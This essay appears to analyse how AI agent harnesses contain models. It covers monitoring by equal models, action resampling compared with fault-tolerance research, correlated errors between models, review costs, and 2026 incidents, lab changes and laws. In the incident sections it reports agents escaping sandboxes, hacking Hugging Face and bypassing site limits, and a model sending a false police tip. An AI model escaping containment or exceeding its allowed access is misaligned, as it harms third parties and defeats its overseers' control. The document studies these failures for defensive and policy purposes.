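Other products have made the same choice, adding checks but leaving the agent's loop as it is. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes virtual machines, fixed rules and several models that screen content and check actions, but the planner still reads outside text that passes the screening. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent that works while its user is away, has a separate check on each action, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

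No major agent appears to use the full split by default. *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored 2026 article in SC Media by a practitioner at the security company Sophos, found no mainstream harness that had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern, and no production-ready version of CaMeL.

The labels may spread sooner than the separation of the planner from the model that reads untrusted data. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service can already label material from public projects as untrusted and material from private projects as private, if the customer turns the feature on. Microsoft wants to add such labels and rules to the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool's maker could then write them once for all customers, which would remove much of the upkeep deployers now do.

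## Review by an equal model and a second attempt: lessons from fault tolerance

Untrusted monitoring and action resampling are easier to add than CaMeL because the agent keeps its usual loop. The harness adds a review for untrusted monitoring and another attempt for action resampling. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear control systems began studying both ideas in the 1970s, under the name fault tolerance, because they needed systems that would keep working despite software mistakes. They found that separate attempts at the same problem often go wrong in the same place.

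### Recovery blocks

*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), first published in 1975, introduced the recovery block, which runs a routine and tests the result. If the test fails, it restores the earlier state and tries another routine. Randell was mainly concerned with design errors left in the software rather than hardware failures.

Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, gives the example of sorting a list. In plain words, the block is:

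```
ensure   the list is in order and its sum is unchanged
by       the fastest sorting routine
else by  a second sorting routine
else by  a slow, simple one
else     report an error
```

It works like this:

1. The first routine sorts the list. Just before it changes a value for the first time, the system saves the old one.
2. The program applies the test to the result.
3. If the result passes, the program skips the other routines and continues.
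4. If it fails, the system puts the saved values back and runs the next routine from the same starting point.
5. If every routine fails, the whole block fails. When that block is part of a larger one, the system goes back further and tries the larger block's next routine.

The test is only a partial check. Comparing sums is quicker than checking that every item is still there, but a routine that turned 5, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 would pass.

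Action resampling has the same structure as a recovery block. The agent's proposed action is the first routine, the reviewer is the test, and the resampled action is the alternative. But programmers deliberately write a recovery block's alternatives differently, whereas a resampled action comes from the same model with the same information. Melliar-Smith reports a suggestion from NASA staff to keep an older, thoroughly checked version of a program as the fallback for a newer one. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a replacement action written by a trusted model, which would be safer to use but often less capable.

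Melliar-Smith also worked out what limits the benefit. Suppose a routine makes random errors at a rate *r*, the test misses a share *g* of them, and systematic errors occur at a rate *s* and affect the alternatives and the test alike. For a single block with at least two routines, the rate of undetected errors is roughly:

*g* × *r* + *s*

The number of alternatives barely affects the total error rate, because when errors are rare, a third or fourth routine hardly ever runs. A better test therefore helps more than another alternative. The recovery block doesn't reduce *s*, the rate of systematic errors. Suppose random errors occur at a rate of 1% and systematic ones at 0.2%. A test that misses a tenth of the random errors would cut the total from 1.2% to 0.3%, but a test ten times better would only bring it down to 0.21%.

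Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the same procedure with language models. One model answers a question, another checks the answer, and the first keeps trying until the checker accepts. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the checker's precision, the share of answers it accepts that are right. Experiments with up to ten attempts agreed well with this prediction.

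The same arithmetic applies to actions, and it shows that resampling works well against occasional slips but poorly against misunderstandings. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad actions and never blocks a good one. If 1% of the agent's draws are bad, about 0.1% of the accepted actions will be bad. But if the agent has misunderstood the request and 90% of its draws are bad, about 47% of the accepted actions will be bad, however many redraws the harness allows.

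### What the harness can undo

A recovery block can restore the earlier state because it changes only the computer's memory. The usual advice was to keep irreversible operations, such as printing, outside the block. An agent's actions often have effects that no harness can undo, such as a sent email, a payment or a published file.

The simplest solution is to review an action before running it, so that the harness can discard a rejected action without having to restore anything. Auto mode and Auto-review handle the actions they review this way. But the reviewer has to predict what the action will do, which is hard when a command runs a script.

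Reviewing the result of an action is more informative, but it requires a way to undo the action. Version control can undo most edits inside a project, but not edits to files it does not track. A harness could also run the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, check what changed, and copy the changes across only if they pass. That would be a full recovery block, but only for effects that stay inside the copy. An agent can send a correction to an email but cannot unsend it, so any action with outside effects must be reviewed before it runs.

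The harness also has to decide how far back to go. If an agent misread a web page ten steps ago, the misreading is still in the conversation when the agent generates its latest action again, and the new action will probably repeat the mistake. Nested recovery blocks handle this by returning to an earlier point once the alternatives at the later point have failed. An agent's harness could do the same, but it would have to rewind the conversation as well as the files.

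Teams of agents make this harder. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper also named the "domino effect", in which one error leaves several interacting processes unable to recover because nobody has coordinated their restore points. If one agent has passed a wrong figure to two others, undoing that agent's work is not enough, because the other two may have used the figure and passed on their results. Holding messages between agents until a review is complete would avoid much of this, but the agents would spend more time waiting.

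### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A related technique, N-version programming, runs several versions of a program and takes the majority answer. Its promise depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million. By the same reasoning, a second model looks like a powerful check on the first.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs used simulated radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Each was given a different set of cases so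 that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures were independent by estimating each program's failure rate and calculating how often two or more should fail on the same case by chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts that number at 127. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. The shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates cannot be the whole explanation.

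Any competent programmer might make some of these mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounding. More than one program recognised only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

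Supporters of the technique objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, and did not claim that the technique is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening.

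| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more should fail by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Cases where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Within each programming language, the agents' joint failures in 2026 were 17 to 155 times as common as expected by chance, so the smaller excess that year does not mean that their mistakes were more independent. The most common mistake, made by programs from several companies' agents, was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

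Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases to 131, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, presumably because two of their three members shared a mistake. A second opinion can therefore help even when it isn't independent, but it corrects unusual faults much better than shared ones.

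### Shared errors in language models

Language models have more in common than students at two universities, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

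Using a model from another company solves only part of this. Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points on that set and seven on another. But two closely related Meta models, one built from the other's line, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and a copy of the agent's own model would be even more closely related to the agent.

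Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could weaken AI oversight just as people rely on it more. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that as developers remove unusual mistakes through testing, shared mistakes make up more of those that remain.

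*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation is partly built into the measure.

Agreement on wrong answers is also not quite the same as approving a wrong action, because a reviewer can reject an action without knowing the right one. Studies of models as checkers are more relevant. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking improved results least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Stronger models were worse than weaker ones at checking their own work but better at checking the work of other families.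 One possible reason is that the newer models already check themselves while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output than when they review it in a fresh conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. A harness can avoid most of this bias by sending each review as a separate request, as auto mode and Auto-review already do.

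The other effect remains even then. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh conversations and without being told which model had produced each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Judging answers about medical images is very different from reviewing shell commands, but the result suggests that some blind spots belong to the model and that changing the conversation won't remove them.

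Review by the same model can still work. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the reviewer has a narrower job, can look up evidence for one claim, and may have several attempts to compare or a list of checks learned from past failures. Similarly, a person who rereads a contract the next day with a checklist will catch mistakes, though probably not a misunderstanding of the law.

Deployers need to know how often the reviewer misses the mistakes their own agent makes. Suppose an agent takes one bad action in 1,000. A reviewer that misses 10% of bad actions in a general test should let through one in 10,000. If it misses half of this agent's mistakes, it lets through one in 2,000. The review still halves the number of bad actions, but five times as many get through as the deployer expected. Testing the reviewer on other models' mistakes could easily produce this error, and Khullar and colleagues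 give the same warning about fixed test sets.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can show that software versions fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. Showing with 95% confidence that two models fail together on fewer than one case in a million takes about three million cases without a joint failure. Deployers who need that level of safety will have to get it from permission limits, which do not depend on a model's judgement.

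### The cost of reviews and redraws

The earlier cost formula extends easily to repeated redraws. As before, one agent step costs 1 and a review costs *m*. If the harness sends a share *q* of all actions for review, redraws a share *d* of all actions *k* times each, and has every redraw reviewed, the added cost per action is:

*q* × *m* + *d* × *k* × (1 + *m*)

| Arrangement | *q* | *m* | *d* | *k* | Added cost |
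|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap review at the sandbox boundary | 7.2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Cheap review of every action | 100% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Equal-cost review of every action | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, redrawing 1% of actions three times | 100% | 1 | 1% | 3 | 106% |

The 7.2% comes from the snapshot of OpenAI's internal use that Trębacz and colleagues published. The review cost of 0.2 is only an illustration. A reviewer that uses the agent's own model can cost less than the agent, because a short verdict takes less output than a long piece of code, but one that reads the whole conversation and investigates could cost more.

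Cost depends far more on the share of actions reviewed than on redraws. A sandbox that settles 93% of actions without review cuts the cost of review about fourteenfold, while redrawing one action in a hundred adds little. Even the most expensive arrangement in the table costs less than CaMeL, which needed nearly three times as much text as an unprotected agent. But if review costs as much as the agent itself, reviewing every action doubles the bill. That would be hard to justify for routine coding and is more plausible for an agent with access to something valuable.

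Delay follows the same formula if *m* stands for time instead of money and each step waits for the one before. If an agent takes ten seconds per step and a review takes two, reviewing every action adds two seconds per action, while reviewing 7.2% of them adds only 0.14 seconds on average. But an action redrawn three times would be delayed by a minute if the reviewer were as slow as the agent. The harness could run all three redraws at once, and then their reviews, which would reduce the delay to 20 seconds for the same money.

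More reviews also mean more false alarms. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, reviewing only 7.2% of actions would cut the chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-action session from about one in three to about 3%. The 3% figure is probably too low, since actions that reach a sandbox boundary look riskier than average. Redrawing won't resolve every false alarm either, because a reviewer that objects to something the task needs will probably object to each redraw as well.

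The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. Suppose either reviewer can block an action and each misses 10% of bad actions. Together they might miss only 1%, or they might still miss 10% if they have the same blind spots. In either case, the deployer pays for both reviewers and gets nearly twice as many false alarms.

OpenAI trained its automatic code reviewer as part of the same models that write code in Codex. The reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company. OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy checks.

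On the five-part scale, reviewing an action before it runs scores low for code changed if the harness already pauses for approval, and medium if it doesn't. Restoring files and conversations afterward would raise that to medium or high. Running cost ranges from low to high, depending almost entirely on *q* and *m*. Broken compatibility is low to medium because of false alarms. Upkeep looks low because there are few rules to write, but a deployer who relies on two models failing differently has to measure that difference again whenever either model changes. The vendor or its customers pay for the extra model calls.

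### What products already do

Something close to untrusted monitoring is already common, since auto mode, Auto-review and OpenAI's code reviewer all use a model from the agent's own maker. Neither company has published measurements of how often agent and reviewer fail on the same action. The evidence favours a reviewer that differs somewhat from the agent, but no major coding agent appears to use a competing company's model as its reviewer by default. Doing so would require a vendor to pay a rival and send it customers' code.

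OpenAI also uses a modified form of the second attempt. Trębacz and colleagues report that an agent given Auto-review's reason for a denial then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. A recovery block instead hides the failure from the next routine and logs it for engineers to study later.

If the agent misunderstood the task, blind resampling, which requests another action without showing the agent the refusal, would probably repeat the error. It is more cautious when the model's aims are in doubt, because the agent can't base its second attempt on what the refusal revealed about the reviewer. No major coding agent's documentation appears to describe blind resampling. Vendors have had little commercial reason to build it, since most of the problems their customers report come from mistakes. It would take little new code in a harness that already holds actions for review.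 The harness would remove the refused action from the conversation, record it elsewhere and request another.

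## Incidents and laws of 2026: pressure from outside the product

Vendors had a commercial reason to put sandboxes and automatic reviewers into coding agents, because both save users from answering permission prompts. That reason doesn't apply inside the laboratories, where researchers train and test models before release. Customers don't see those systems, and cutting them off from the internet makes much of the work harder. Developers' internal practices are therefore a better test of whether incidents and laws lead them to adopt more controls than they would for convenience alone.

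During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic considers the harm minimal.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

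OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the lasting changes. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside a sandbox that limits their privileges, a virtual machine, and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape, which shows engineers where the barriers are weak. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, because it concluded from the July incident that sandboxing alone could not contain highly capable models.

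OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As the model leaves research and gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The strictest isolation therefore applies where it doesn't inconvenience customers.

OpenAI also built Control Room, a central off switch for research, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the models checks that ID with Control Room before producing any output. If a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room cancels the job's permission, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, the software fails closed, refusing all requests.

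OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers' code is scattered and changes often, but all of it must reach a model through a few uniform routes. A harness offers the same advantage. Control Room limits how long a bad run lasts, but an agent can do a lot in 35 seconds, so something faster has to stop the first bad action.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

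Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default they should run those tests without internet access, check the isolation before every evaluation, and monitor each run as it happens.

After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In its tests, new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, though the company already knew about those cases.

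Monitoring had also been slow. One of the October cases was a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic discovered only in late September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable".

These changes were much more burdensome than adding a sandbox to a coding agent. OpenAI restructured its research systems, both companies lost training or testing time, and evaluations that need the live web stopped working. The developers bore nearly all of this burden, without the reduction in permission prompts that a sandbox brings.

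### How far the incidents explain the changes

The clearest link is between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's response. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted it to review its own records, starting on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet.

Outside scrutiny then led Anthropic to an incident its first review had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company initially searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, it noticed a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

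OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives a second reason, besides the incidents, for tightening safeguards: preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Politics also played some part. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI attributed the delay to the model falling short of its standards on unauthorised behaviour.

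Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, months before it knew of any of these incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company was worried about attackers stealing a powerful model and about the growing number of agents working inside its own systems, so ordinary self-interest can evidently motivate a lot of containment.

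That effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Most plausibly, more capable models would have forced stricter isolation eventually, and the incidents directed it at evaluations and made it happen sooner, much as Spectre sped up Chrome's Site Isolation.

### What the laws require

Legislators mostly chose duties other than containment, which they could have required directly by, for example, telling developers to test agents offline. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

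| | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside scrutiny | Particular containment measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow one | To the state, within 15 days | No audit | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish one | To the state, within 72 hours | No audit | None |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish one | To the state | Annual audits from 2028 | None |
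| EU code | Submit one to the EU's AI Office | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Lists sandboxes, but accepts equivalents |

SB 53 covers containment indirectly. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must then follow that framework, and Fortune (2026) notes that the act also forbids misleading statements about compliance. But the developer chooses what the framework promises. If it promises to test without internet access, the state can enforce that, while a promise of "appropriate isolation" commits it to very little.

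Safety commitments need enforcement even when they are clear. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a new coding model without the safeguards it had promised.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow range of incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI didn't have to report the July break-in, because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute has one further category, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but it applies only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is such an evaluation, but an agent that escapes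 and does moderate damage can easily fall outside the reporting duty.

New York's act gives developers less time to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law adds the most because it is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether the sandbox described in a framework exists and whether anyone has turned it off, but the first audits are more than a year away.

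The EU code comes closest to prescribing a measure. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its security appendix lists sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, among the defences against insider threats, which include a model trying to copy itself out. Signatories can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. That flexibility is sensible when OpenAI rebuilt its Linux sandbox within a year, but it also gives companies more room to argue that a weak measure is good enough.

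### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office's claim that the company developed and tested advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment it had not properly secured.

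The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, legal claims that long predate AI law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on any of this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

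The money at stake could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might count differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. His request for a court order matters more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring and secure its testing environments. If Bonta wins the order, OpenAI will have a legal duty to contain its agents in particular ways. None of the three state laws imposes such a duty.

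OpenAI's main changes began in August, before Bonta opened his formal investigation, so the suit itself can't have caused them, though the expectation of legal trouble may have contributed. A coalition of 15 states separately demanded that the company stop the testing behind the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

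### Faster adoption or more paperwork

The July episode is good evidence for public disclosure but much weaker evidence for the reporting duties now in law. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its records, stop its tests and add new barriers, all within weeks. On KQED's reading, no law required OpenAI to make that announcement. A report under SB 53 goes to a state office, where Anthropic's engineers would not have read it.

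The case that such laws produce paperwork is fairly strong so far. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's safety practices line up with SB 53 and the EU code. Under it, the company's older framework still governs how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The Hugging Face incident happened less than two months later. Writing the document may have improved something that outsiders can't observe, but it either did not reveal the weakness that mattered in the incident or did not lead OpenAI to fix it.

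A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Competition could explain that just as well, since a company that pauses loses ground to rivals that carry on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common legal minimum would ease that problem better than frameworks that each company writes for itself.

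Liability has a similar drawback, because lawsuits based on voluntary reports could make such reports rarer unless the law also penalizes companies that don't disclose. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports about its models and its monitoring, including some from the autumn, when the company had begun publishing cases of misalignment under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and a competitor that disclosed nothing has given prosecutors far less evidence to use.

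Independent assessment might help with both problems, because an outsider can check the containment directly instead of relying on what the company chooses to publish. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. METR will examine monitoring, and Apollo will assess whether the safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers.

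Critics doubt that the access is deep enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI expects to deepen the access over time. Even limited scrutiny seems useful, since the fourth incident at Anthropic surfaced before METR had examined anything.

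### Companies that only use agents

The state laws apply to a handful of companies that develop the largest models, and the EU code also applies to model developers. An ordinary business that gives an agent its passwords and turns off the sandbox has no duty under the state laws or the code, although other laws, such as those on data protection, may apply.

Federal guidance doesn't generally bind private companies either. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for teams of agents. The catalogue already includes least privilege and is mandatory for federal agencies. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was still asking companies and researchers how to secure agents.

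In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to go further and require developers, hosting services, deployers and even users to secure the systems they control. Small firms could not build their own containment to meet such a duty, so they would have to rely on vendors' defaults and on settings their administrators can enforce. The rule would therefore work mainly by changing what customers demand from a few harness makers.
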